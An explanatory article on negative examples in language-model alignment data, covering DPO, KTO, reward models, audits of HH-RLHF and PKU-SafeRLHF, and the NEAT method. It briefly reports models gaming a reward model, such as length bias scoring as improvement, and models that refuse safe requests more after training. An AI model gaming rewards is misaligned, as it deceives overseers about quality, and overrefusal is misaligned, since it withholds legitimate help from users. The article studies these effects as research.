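# Negative Examples in Alignment Datasets, and How Dataset Composition Affects Harmful and Biased Outputs

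## What counts as a negative example?

A negative example, in the training of language models, is a response that the training data marks as undesirable. For example, a dataset might include a request for help with a theft and an answer that gives the help, labelled so that training steers the model away from that answer. A demonstration, the more familiar kind of training material, is a response for the model to copy. Public datasets of both kinds exist, and much of the open research on safe chatbots uses a handful of them. Some researchers claim that these datasets contain too few negative examples of harmful or biased responses, and that this makes models worse. Testing that claim requires more than counting harmful sentences, because the same sentence can push a model towards harm or away from it depending on its role in the data.

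### Learning by imitation

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a cake recipe or a racist rant with equal fluency, and it doesn't reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it that habit. Developers collect an instruction dataset, which pairs prompts with responses, and train the model to make those responses more likely. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models. A special token separated each prompt from its answer, and the team set the loss (the number that training minimizes) to zero on the prompt's tokens, so the model learned only from the answers. Instead of using millions of third-party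 examples, the team collected 27,540 higher-quality ones. In one, the user asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the response declines and suggests constructive feedback.

That example contains a refusal but no roast, because SFT examples have no field for the response developers don't want. Training on the refusal lowers the roast's probability only indirectly, by raising the refusal's probability when the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

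### Learning by comparison

A preference dataset has a place for negative examples. Each entry holds a prompt, two or more responses, and a judgement of which is better. The better one is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

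One way to use such data is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The annotators never supplied any scores, only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into a probability of winning:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

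Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning if it leads by one point, and a 95% chance if it leads by three.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' choices more probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where the difference between the two scores is called the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

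In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the scores are still reliable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward function, the best possible language model under the drift penalty gives each response its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solved for $r$, that equation expresses the score of a response through the probabilities that the language model gives it, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the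 other. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. The logistic function converts the gap between the two terms into the probability of the annotators' ranking, the negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages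 the loss over the dataset.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of a refusal and halved that of the paired harmful answer. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. It would have fallen by the same amount if the refusal had become four times as likely and the harmful answer's probability had not changed, because the loss depends only on how much the refusal's probability has grown relative to the harmful answer's.

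### Four places for one harmful answer

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) quotes a prompt from a public dataset: "How can I conceal my license plate so I can take free gas?" One possible response refuses, explaining that driving off without paying is theft. Another explains how to cover the plate. This second response can enter a model's training in four ways.

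A negative example can be the rejected half of a preference pair, with a refusal as the chosen half. Most people mean this kind of safe-over-unsafe pair when they talk about negative examples in preference data. A reward model trained on the pair learns to score the refusal higher, while DPO directly increases the refusal's probability relative to the rejected response.

The licence-plate answer can also stand alone, with the label "unsafe". *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name from Peking University, which has such labels on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, along with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The team used the labels to train a moderation filter and a "cost model", a counterpart to the reward model that scores harmfulness. Each response carries a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if it is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless,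 and the loss contains the term $-\log \sigma(s \cdot C(x,y))$, where $C$ is the cost. Minimising this term pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below. The language model never trains on the licence-plate answer here. The label affects it later, when the cost model penalises similar answers that the language model writes.

Training can also use a negative example more directly, by lowering the probability of its text. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), an undesirable response contributes the value $\lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$, which training tries to make large. Here $r = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the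 same log-ratio as in DPO, $\lambda_U$ is the weight on undesirable examples, and the baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. The value grows as $r$ falls below $z_0$. This works even if the data contains no refusals. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a cruder method, with a fixed reward of $+1$ for good responses and $-1$ for bad ones. It did as well as DPO on every model they tested except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

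Finally, an instruction dataset can include the answer as the response to imitate. SFT will then raise the probability of each of its tokens, as it would for any other target response. Nothing marks the answer as wrong, so it is not a negative example, however harmful it is. A dataset could consist entirely of such harmful answers and contain no negative examples.

Conditional SFT, which Ethayarajh and colleagues used as a baseline, is a borderline case. It trains the model to imitate both good and bad responses, each preceded by a control token that marks which kind it is. Whoever runs the model later supplies only the token for good responses. A harmful answer marked as bad counts as a negative example, because the mark is what defines one. However, the model is also trained to produce that answer when given the token for bad responses.

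### Better is not the same as good

A relative label ranks one response above another, while an absolute label classifies a single response as safe or unsafe. A reward model trained only on relative labels has no zero point that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from score differences alone. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the differences nor the predicted choices, a result Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. The cost model of Ji and colleagues, whose training included absolute labels, does have such a zero point. When human raters graded responses for safety, a cost of zero fell between the highest grade they counted as unsafe and the lowest they counted as safe.

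D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give a numerical example of how training on preference pairs can go wrong. If the chosen response in each pair deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, but the model's own responses already deserve 9, raising the probability of the chosen responses may make the model worse.

The real pair behind the licence-plate prompt, from PKU-SafeRLHF, contains no refusal. The chosen response advises that hiding the plate in the trunk would be more useful, and the rejected one is "Well, is there anything that would actually help?" Kumar and colleagues read the chosen response as assistance with a crime and the rejected one as none. On that reading the pair is reversed, meaning that the chosen response is harmful and the rejected one is safer. Their other example comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of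 about 160,000 pairs from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal.

Kumar and colleagues explain the second case by saying that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe, but that can be true of only part of the dataset. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports that annotators selected the more helpful response in one portion, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful responses and selected the more harmful one. Even in that second portion the label is relative, because the less harmful response may still be harmful.

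When Kumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge every response, it rated 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected responses safe. They call the dataset's labels "effectively inverted", but their counts do not support this. At most 2.1% of the pairs can have a harmful chosen response and a safe rejected one. In the other pairs with an unsafe chosen response, both responses are unsafe. Such a pair is reversed only if the annotators chose the worse response, and rating each response safe or unsafe does not show whether they did.

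Meta's own safety data shows the same mixture more clearly, because its annotators recorded whether each response was safe as well as which one they preferred. The chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Touvron and colleagues left out any pair with an unsafe response chosen over a safe one, because they assumed people would prefer the safer response anyway.

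Absolute labels are easy to convert into relative ones. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training with DPO, builds its preference pairs from the safe and unsafe flags in PKU-SafeRLHF. Converting relative labels into absolute ones is risky. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two single examples and labeled the chosen one desirable. This worked well for general response quality, but if both responses in a pair were unsafe, it would label a harmful answer desirable.

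### What a pair can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference concerns a feature that differs between the two responses, while an expressed preference concerns a feature that predicts which response the annotators picked. In the paper's example, the two responses to each prompt take either both secular or both traditional values, so the annotators' choices cannot reveal their views on religion.

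In safety training, a pair of responses doesn't teach a reward model to distinguish safe from unsafe if both are safe or both are unsafe. If every pair in a dataset consists of two refusals, and annotators keep choosing the warmer one, the model will learn to score warmth. Any credit it gives for refusing is added to both scores and cancels out when they are compared, so the data doesn't train the model to make that credit large, or even positive. In nearly half of Meta's safety pairs, both responses were safe. Pairs of two unsafe responses can still teach a model to prefer a mild harm to a serious one.

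Besides measurability, a negative example requires annotators to prefer the safe response, which they do not always do. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to choose refusals of violent or illegal requests, while voters on the chatbot-comparison site LMArena tended to vote against refusals.

### Amount, label and contrast

The complaint that datasets hold too few negative examples can therefore refer to different shortages. The amount of harmful text is the easiest to measure, because a classifier can do it in an afternoon. PKU-SafeRLHF has plenty of harmful text, but when Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, they were left with 6,962 of the 43,452 pairs they started with.

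Harmful outputs became less frequent because the data marked the harmful response as wrong and a safe response as right. Simply adding more harmful text does not reduce them, and it makes them more frequent if the text is used as chosen responses or demonstrations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they warn that someone could use their dataset to train a harmful assistant.

Even among correctly labelled pairs, the clarity of the contrast can vary. It depends partly on how much better one response is than the other. Meta's safety reward model picked the right response in 94.3% of test pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better", but in only 55.3% of those where they saw next to no difference, which is barely better than chance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues stress that clarity also depends on how much else differs between the two responses. A one-line refusal and a harmful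 answer in twelve numbered steps differ in safety, length and layout, and the label doesn't show which of these the annotator cared about. To reduce such differences, they have a stronger model make small edits to a weak response, then use the edited version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The two responses in their pairs shared 43% of their tokens on average, against 18% for pairs in which a judge picked between the outputs of other models. They did this to improve general quality. For safety, the same method would keep the tone and length of the licence-plate answer and change only the part that helps with the theft.

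## Where does the claim of scarcity come from?

Qiao and colleagues made the claim in an October 2024 paper that introduced a training method called NEAT (negative-prompt-driven alignment). They argued that two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contain too few responses that contradict human values, and that training on them therefore does too little to discourage harmful or biased outputs. In UltraFeedback, four different language models answer each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

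Qiao and colleagues based their conclusion that explicit negative examples are scarce on HH-RLHF, where about 25% of pairs have a reward margin above 1.0 and fewer than 0.5% have one above 5.0. But a reward margin doesn't measure how many harmful responses are marked as wrong.

### What the percentages mean

Reward margins are easier to interpret as probabilities. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, as they do for the reward model in NEAT's experiments, a margin of 1.0 means the chosen response has a 73% chance of being preferred over the rejected one, and a margin of 5.0 means a 99.3% chance. That probability is at least 73% in about a quarter of HH-RLHF's pairs, and at least 99.3% in fewer than one in 200.

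The people who labelled this dataset often disagreed about which response was better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If every pair had a margin of about 1.0, two people would each pick the better response with probability 0.73 and would agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), which is close to the real rate. Actual margins vary from pair to pair, but with this much disagreement, an accurate reward model could not give most pairs the large margins that near certainty requires, whatever the conversations were about.

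### Contrast without harm, and harm without contrast

A pair can clear the 1.0 threshold without teaching a model anything about avoiding harm. In the NEAT paper's sample pair, two replies about vampire films differ by 1.625 points, which corresponds to an 84% chance that the higher-scoring reply wins, but neither reply is harmful.

Conversely, a dataset could be full of dangerous advice and still have tiny margins, because two equally harmful replies have a margin near zero.

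Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the examples each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was below zero, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even after training on the annotators' choices. Many other averages were close to zero. The average was 0.0027, for example, for a pair in which a user wants help with a running routine and both replies only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind.

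At the other extreme, a user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. This pair had a large average margin, 9.16, and is the kind of negative example that Qiao and colleagues want more of. Kumar and colleagues found a request for Elizabeth Warren's address in the same dataset, but with the labels reversed. To find out how common each kind is, someone has to read the responses or classify them for safety.

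Small and negative margins can also indicate wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs, it agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They also trained reward models on just the fifth of the training data with the lowest margins. These models did worse than random guessing, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels in that fifth improved them. Correcting these labels is a different remedy from adding negative examples.

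### The reward model behind the scores

Margins also depend on the reward model used. NEAT uses sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024), a public reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The code repository *RLHF Reward Modeling* lists it as a Bradley-Terry model. Its listed test scores are the same as those Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RLHF Workflow* for a model they trained on ten public datasets.

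Those ten datasets contain about 849,000 pairs. Only 26,874 of them, or 3%, come from PKU-SafeRLHF, the only one of the ten built around safety labels. HH-RLHF contributes 115,396 pairs, but these may not include any of its safety data, because *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives exactly the same number for a dataset it calls "HH-RLHF-Helpful". If that label is right, the reward model never trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the version of HH-RLHF it describes.

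The reward model can still tell safe responses from unsafe ones much of the time. Dong and colleagues report 87.8% accuracy on the safety portion of RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs. An older model trained without the extra safety data scored 55.0%, though it also had a weaker base model. But accuracy measures only which response scored higher, not by how much. If a refusal scores half a point above a harmful answer, RewardBench counts the result as correct, but the gap is below both of Qiao and colleagues' thresholds. A reward model with little safety training could therefore make clear negative examples look weak.

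### How NEAT adds negative examples

NEAT's answer to the supposed shortage is to have a language model write its own bad responses. For each question in the training data, the method works as follows:

1. A negative prompt, which is an instruction to respond badly, is added to the question, and the model generates undesirable responses. Positive prompts, which ask for helpful and harmless answers, can supply better ones.
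2. The reward model scores the responses, which puts them in order.
3. A ranking loss trains the language model to give higher-scoring responses more probability than lower-scoring ones.
4. An imitation loss raises the probability of a good response, as SFT does.
5. A further penalty lowers the probability of the worst response.

Suppose three replies to a question about a noisy neighbour score 1, −2 and −7. The ranking loss acts on the order of all three. The imitation loss makes the first more likely, and the penalty makes the last less likely, even if the model already ranks it below the others. Such penalties need careful limits, since lowering probabilities too much can damage a model's ordinary writing.

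The worst response here is the one with the lowest score, which is not necessarily harmful. If the question is about how to pick a lock, that response may well be harmful, but if it is about vampire films, the response may just be rude or useless. The penalty will then teach the model to avoid rudeness or uselessness. NEAT guarantees a supply of low-scoring responses, but how many are harmful depends on the questions and the wording of the negative prompts.

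### What the results support

NEAT reached a reward of −3.432, compared with −4.045 for DPO and −3.910 for RRHF, an earlier method that also trains on ranked responses. These are Bradley-Terry scores, so only the differences between them matter. A response that scores 0.613 higher than another, which is NEAT's lead over DPO, has a 65% chance of winning a comparison. For NEAT's lead of 0.478 over RRHF, the chance is 62%.

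When Qiao and colleagues added positive prompts, the reward rose by a further 0.872 points, to −2.56. This gain is larger than NEAT's lead over DPO. By the paper's own measure, improved positive examples helped at least as much as the negative examples that motivated the method.

The measure is also a problem, because the same reward model supplied the scores for both training and the final test. A method that trains on a reward model's scores will tend to do well on those scores, even where they are wrong. Dong and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained a language model with their reward model. The language model's responses became much longer, and they suspected that the reward model was biased towards length. A test with the same reward model would have counted some of that extra length as an improvement.

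Qiao and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 30 samples as a second opinion. That is too few to settle much, because even if two methods were equally good, one of them would win 18 or more of 30 comparisons against the other by chance nearly one time in five, assuming no ties.

More importantly, the paper does not test for harmful or biased output. A higher reward could come from safer answers, or from clearer or more complete ones. No experiment varies the number of negative examples while holding the prompts, losses and good responses fixed, so we cannot tell how much of NEAT's advantage comes from the negatives, or whether a dataset with more of them would produce a less harmful model. No other team appears to have repeated the count or the experiments.

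### Older versions of the complaint

Other researchers had complained about weak contrast before NEAT, usually without claiming that harmful examples were missing. In January 2024 Wang and colleagues wrote that most preference data shows low preference strength. They explained that both responses in a pair tend to be alike because they usually come from the same model answering the same prompt. A few months later, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reported that a reward model's predicted margins on HH-RLHF clustered near zero. It used GPT-4 to rate how much better each chosen response was and added those ratings to the loss, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) removed "vague" pairs from HH-RLHF, along with pairs in which even the chosen response was toxic.

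In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to Qiao and colleagues. They also complained that the good responses in preference data are hard to tell apart from the bad ones, but they attributed this to noise in the good responses. They proposed training on human-labelled negative examples alone, which makes sense only if the existing negatives are worth using.

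Later work supports the narrower point that contrast matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built DPO pairs from responses at different positions in the range of reward scores. Pairs with small margins gave poor results. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward with a rejected one two below, which beat pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the tenth of their data with the largest margins did not produce the best reward model. The training loss on that tenth fell quickly to zero, which they attributed to the model learning surface patterns. Both results concern general quality or agreement with annotators rather than harm.

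The closest precedent for NEAT is a method called *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which did include a test of harmlessness. Yang and colleagues generated each preference pair from two nearly identical prompts, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. The reply to the first automatically became the chosen response. The researchers kept the prompts similar so that the replies would differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

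One comparison in the RLCD paper bears directly on the value of negative examples. It compares RLCD, which uses both harmless and harmful replies, with a baseline trained by SFT on the harmless replies alone. Human raters compared the two models' answers to 200 harmlessness prompts, on a scale where 4.5 for each side is a tie. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the training replies, RLCD scored 4.51 for harmlessness and the baseline 4.49. With a 30-billion-parameter generator, the scores were 4.80 and 4.20. GPT-4 found a bigger difference, picking RLCD's answer as less harmful in 69.7% of comparisons with the smaller generator and 64.5% with the larger one.

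The human raters favoured RLCD by 5.73 to 3.27 with the smaller generator on a separate set of ordinary requests for help, where the negative prompt asked for an unhelpful reply. Negative examples therefore seem to have helped more with usefulness than with harm. This is uncertain because the baseline lacked negative examples and was also trained differently, with SFT instead of reinforcement learning.

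## What do public preference datasets contain?

Qiao and colleagues inferred a shortage of negative examples from reward margins. Counting the harmful responses is a more direct test, and two teams have done parts of that work. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 responses from HH-RLHF and found a lot of harmful text, much of it marked as the better response. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used language models to label every pair in five newer datasets, which seem to contain very little harmful text.

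Public preference datasets differ in content because their developers had different goals. PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails (an earlier dataset from the same Peking University group) and part of HH-RLHF are meant to make models safer, and their developers included harmful responses on purpose. UltraFeedback, Nvidia's HelpSteer series and TuluDPO, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) assembled for its Tülu 3 models, are mainly meant to make models more useful.

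In the table, "not reported" means the audits give no figure, although the developers may have published one elsewhere. An automatic labeller rated 95–98% of each dataset safe, and "2–5% flagged" refers to the rest.

| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Safety-related prompts | Unsafe among chosen | Unsafe among rejected | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 pairs | Anthropic's models | 26.5% | 43.7% (harmlessness part) | not reported | relative |
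| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 pairs (Kumar and colleagues' version) | not reported | safety dataset | 82.2% | 97.9% | relative and absolute |
| BeaverTails | over 300,000 question-and-answer pairs | not reported | safety dataset | about 45% | not reported | relative and absolute |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 17 language models | 2–5% flagged | not reported | not reported | GPT-4 scores |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | not reported | 2–5% flagged | not reported | not reported | human ratings |
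| HelpSteer3 | not reported | not reported | unsafe items filtered out | not reported | not reported | relative |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | open and proprietary models | 2–5% flagged | not reported | not reported | relative |
| OLMo 2 mixture | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | relative |
| ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | earlier public datasets | 2–5% flagged | not reported | not reported | relative |
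| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | programs with and without planted bugs | 2–5% flagged | not reported | not reported | relative |
| UltraMix (2025) | 190,000 pairs | five of the datasets above | not reported | not reported | not reported | relative |
| Llama 2 safety data (private) | not reported | variants of Meta's model | not reported | 35% | 53% | relative and absolute |

### Harm and failure in HH-RLHF

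About 73% of HH-RLHF's pairs belong to the helpfulness part, which contains conversations about subjects such as cooking or history. The rest belong to the harmlessness part, for which crowdworkers provoked the model and marked the more harmful reply as rejected. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm, and their questions ranged from how to rob a gas station to what the model would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forwards. The data has no severity label to separate the serious questions from the others.

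Chehbouni and colleagues sorted a random tenth of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part by hand. They called a response acceptable if the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Only 11.8% met that standard. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to do anything useful, such as when it repeated the question or asked for more information. One user who wanted a list of perverse words got an unfilled placeholder. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

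The chosen response in a pair can be harmful when both options are. In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The chosen reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could frame instead, while the rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The label records only which reply seemed worse to the annotator.

The harmlessness part contains 42,537 of the dataset's 160,800 training pairs, or 26.5%. If 11.8% of those have an acceptable chosen response, that is about 5,000 pairs, or roughly 3% of the whole dataset. More than 200 models have been trained on the dataset.

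The 3% is not a count of negative examples. It describes the chosen responses, and Chehbouni and colleagues did not classify the rejected ones. The annotators' instructions still allow a rough lower bound. Where the chosen response is harmful, the rejected one should be at least as bad, because an annotator picked it as the more harmful of the two. On that assumption, at least 18,600 of the training pairs contain a harmful response marked as undesirable, or 12% of the dataset. The true number could be more than twice as high, since the rejected response may also be harmful in many of the pairs whose chosen response is not. (The bound is only approximate, because HH-RLHF's annotators often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers.)

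HH-RLHF has thousands of negative examples, but most are not paired with a good response. In 56.3% of the harmlessness pairs that the team read, the chosen response was not harmful, but about four out of five of these responses were failures, such as "I don't understand the question", rather than refusals or explanations. Training on such a pair pushes a model away from the harmful reply and towards the failed one. When the same team trained models on the full dataset, the models refused more unsafe requests, but also more safe ones.

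These percentages are less certain because of how the responses were categorized than because of sampling error, which for 4,200 responses is about one percentage point either way on the 11.8%. Most responses were read by only one of the paper's authors. The team categorized 400 of them a second time and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common each category was, a kappa of 0.50 means that the two readings matched for about 70% of the conversations. In one dispute, a reader called a reply harmful for wishing the Black Lives Matter movement were "less confrontational", while another called it acceptable.

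The disagreements largely cancelled out, with 54 acceptable responses in one reading and 60 in the other, so the overall shares are steadier than the individual verdicts. (The totals for the second reading add up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

The team's definitions also have no category for a straightforward answer to the question about time, which is not a refusal, a failure or a harmful reply. If many prompts in the harmlessness part are this innocent, the 11.8% understates the share of chosen responses that are fine. The team grouped the prompts into ten topics. One consisted of irrelevant questions like the one about time, and the other nine covered matters such as racist language, theft, privacy, violence and drugs.

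The two parts of HH-RLHF also differ in how often they mention particular groups of people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. The words are unevenly distributed between ordinary requests for help and attempts to provoke the model, even though nobody labelled them as good or bad.

More careful selection from similar material gives a better result. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes 58 harmlessness conversations that its contributors made from Anthropic's red-teaming data (records of deliberate attempts to provoke a model). Chehbouni and colleagues read all 58 and found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. Each conversation accounts for nearly two percentage points, but 62% is still far above 11.8%.

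### Safe and unsafe responses in the other safety datasets

BeaverTails annotators judged safety and helpfulness separately. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Developers who want negative examples can therefore use the harmlessness ranking and discard pairs in which both answers are unsafe. With HH-RLHF, they would first have to classify the responses themselves.

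Chehbouni and colleagues report that BeaverTails annotators judged 55% of the outputs harmless and 45% of the preferred responses harmful. These figures add up to 100%, so they presumably describe the same set of responses, but the wording leaves unclear whether that set includes rejected responses. The 45% in the table is therefore uncertain. The team also ran a classifier on the harmless responses, which labeled 19% of them unhelpful. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, human readers found 79% of the harmless chosen responses unhelpful. The 19% and 79% are only loosely comparable because of the different methods, but BeaverTails appears to have much better safe responses for preference pairs.

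PKU-SafeRLHF looks worse on the figures from Kumar and colleagues. Combining GPT-4o-mini's classifications with their count of pairs in which a safe response was chosen over an unsafe one gives a full breakdown. About 16% of pairs are of this kind, 2% have two safe responses, 82% have two unsafe ones, and only about 0.3%, or some 140 pairs, have an unsafe response chosen over a safe one. These percentages assume that all the figures describe the same pairs and that no other filter reduced the count.

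In Meta's private safety data for Llama 2, 18% of the pairs matched a preferred safe response with an unsafe one. PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly the same share of these pairs, but its remaining pairs are very different. Most of Meta's remaining pairs (47% of the total) contained two safe responses, probably because its models had already learned to refuse many of the requests, whereas nearly all of PKU-SafeRLHF's contained two unsafe ones.

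The two datasets would need different repairs. Adding harmful rejected responses to PKU-SafeRLHF would achieve little if 97.9% of its rejected responses are already harmful. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, replacing the chosen one with a good refusal would make the pair a usable negative example. This would also help Meta's data, where 53% of the rejected responses were unsafe and only about a third of those were paired with a safe response. The other 47% of Meta's pairs had two safe responses and would need a harmful one to become negative examples of harm. Qiao and colleagues recommend this kind of addition.

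### Datasets for general usefulness

The shortage looks more plausible in datasets used to improve helpfulness. UltraFeedback has grades for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but no separate grade for harmlessness. HelpSteer2's human annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question could score well on most of these qualities. HelpSteer3's developers filtered out unsafe items, which removed harmful responses whether or not they would have been marked as wrong.

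Djuhera and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, TuluDPO, Code-Preference-Pairs and a mixture named ORPO after a training method. A language model sorted the prompts into twelve kinds of task. Requests for information were the most common kind in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, making up 38% of TuluDPO and 51% of HelpSteer2. None of the twelve categories concerns safety, which the team labelled separately. They found that 95–98% of each dataset was safe.

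That percentage could mean several things, depending on what the safety label describes. When the licence-plate request is paired with a refusal as the chosen response and the harmful answer as the rejected one, the prompt and the rejected response are unsafe, but the chosen response is safe. A dataset made up entirely of such pairs would be 100% safe if the label describes chosen responses, even though every pair contains a negative example. It would be 0% safe if the label describes prompts.

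Djuhera and colleagues do not make clear whether the safety label describes the prompt, the responses or both. Each entry apparently has one safety label, whereas the chosen and rejected responses each have their own reward score. The language label, which the team reports alongside the safety label, describes the prompt. Both details suggest that the safety label describes the prompt too. However, the labels come from a framework introduced in *Magpie* (2024), which checked its own instruction datasets for "harmful instructions or responses" and found potential problems in less than 1% of the data. It is also unclear which model assigned the safety labels. Djuhera and colleagues write in one place that Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, assigned every label except the reward scores, and in another that a dedicated safety model assigned the safety labels.

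If the label describes prompts, between about 5,500 and 13,600 of TuluDPO's 272,898 entries start from an unsafe request. That is a small share of the dataset, but it could be more than the roughly 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs with an acceptable answer to a provocation. The number of these TuluDPO entries with a harmful rejected response is unknown, because both responses may be refusals.

A dataset can contain many negative examples and almost no harmful content. Each pair in Code-Preference-Pairs has a working program with explanations as the chosen response and a version with deliberately inserted bugs as the rejected one. The contrast is often very clear, but it doesn't teach a model anything about hate speech or theft.

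The team also used FsfairX, the reward model that Qiao and colleagues used for NEAT, to check whether the chosen response in each pair was the better one. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The labels in Code-Preference-Pairs matched the scores more often.

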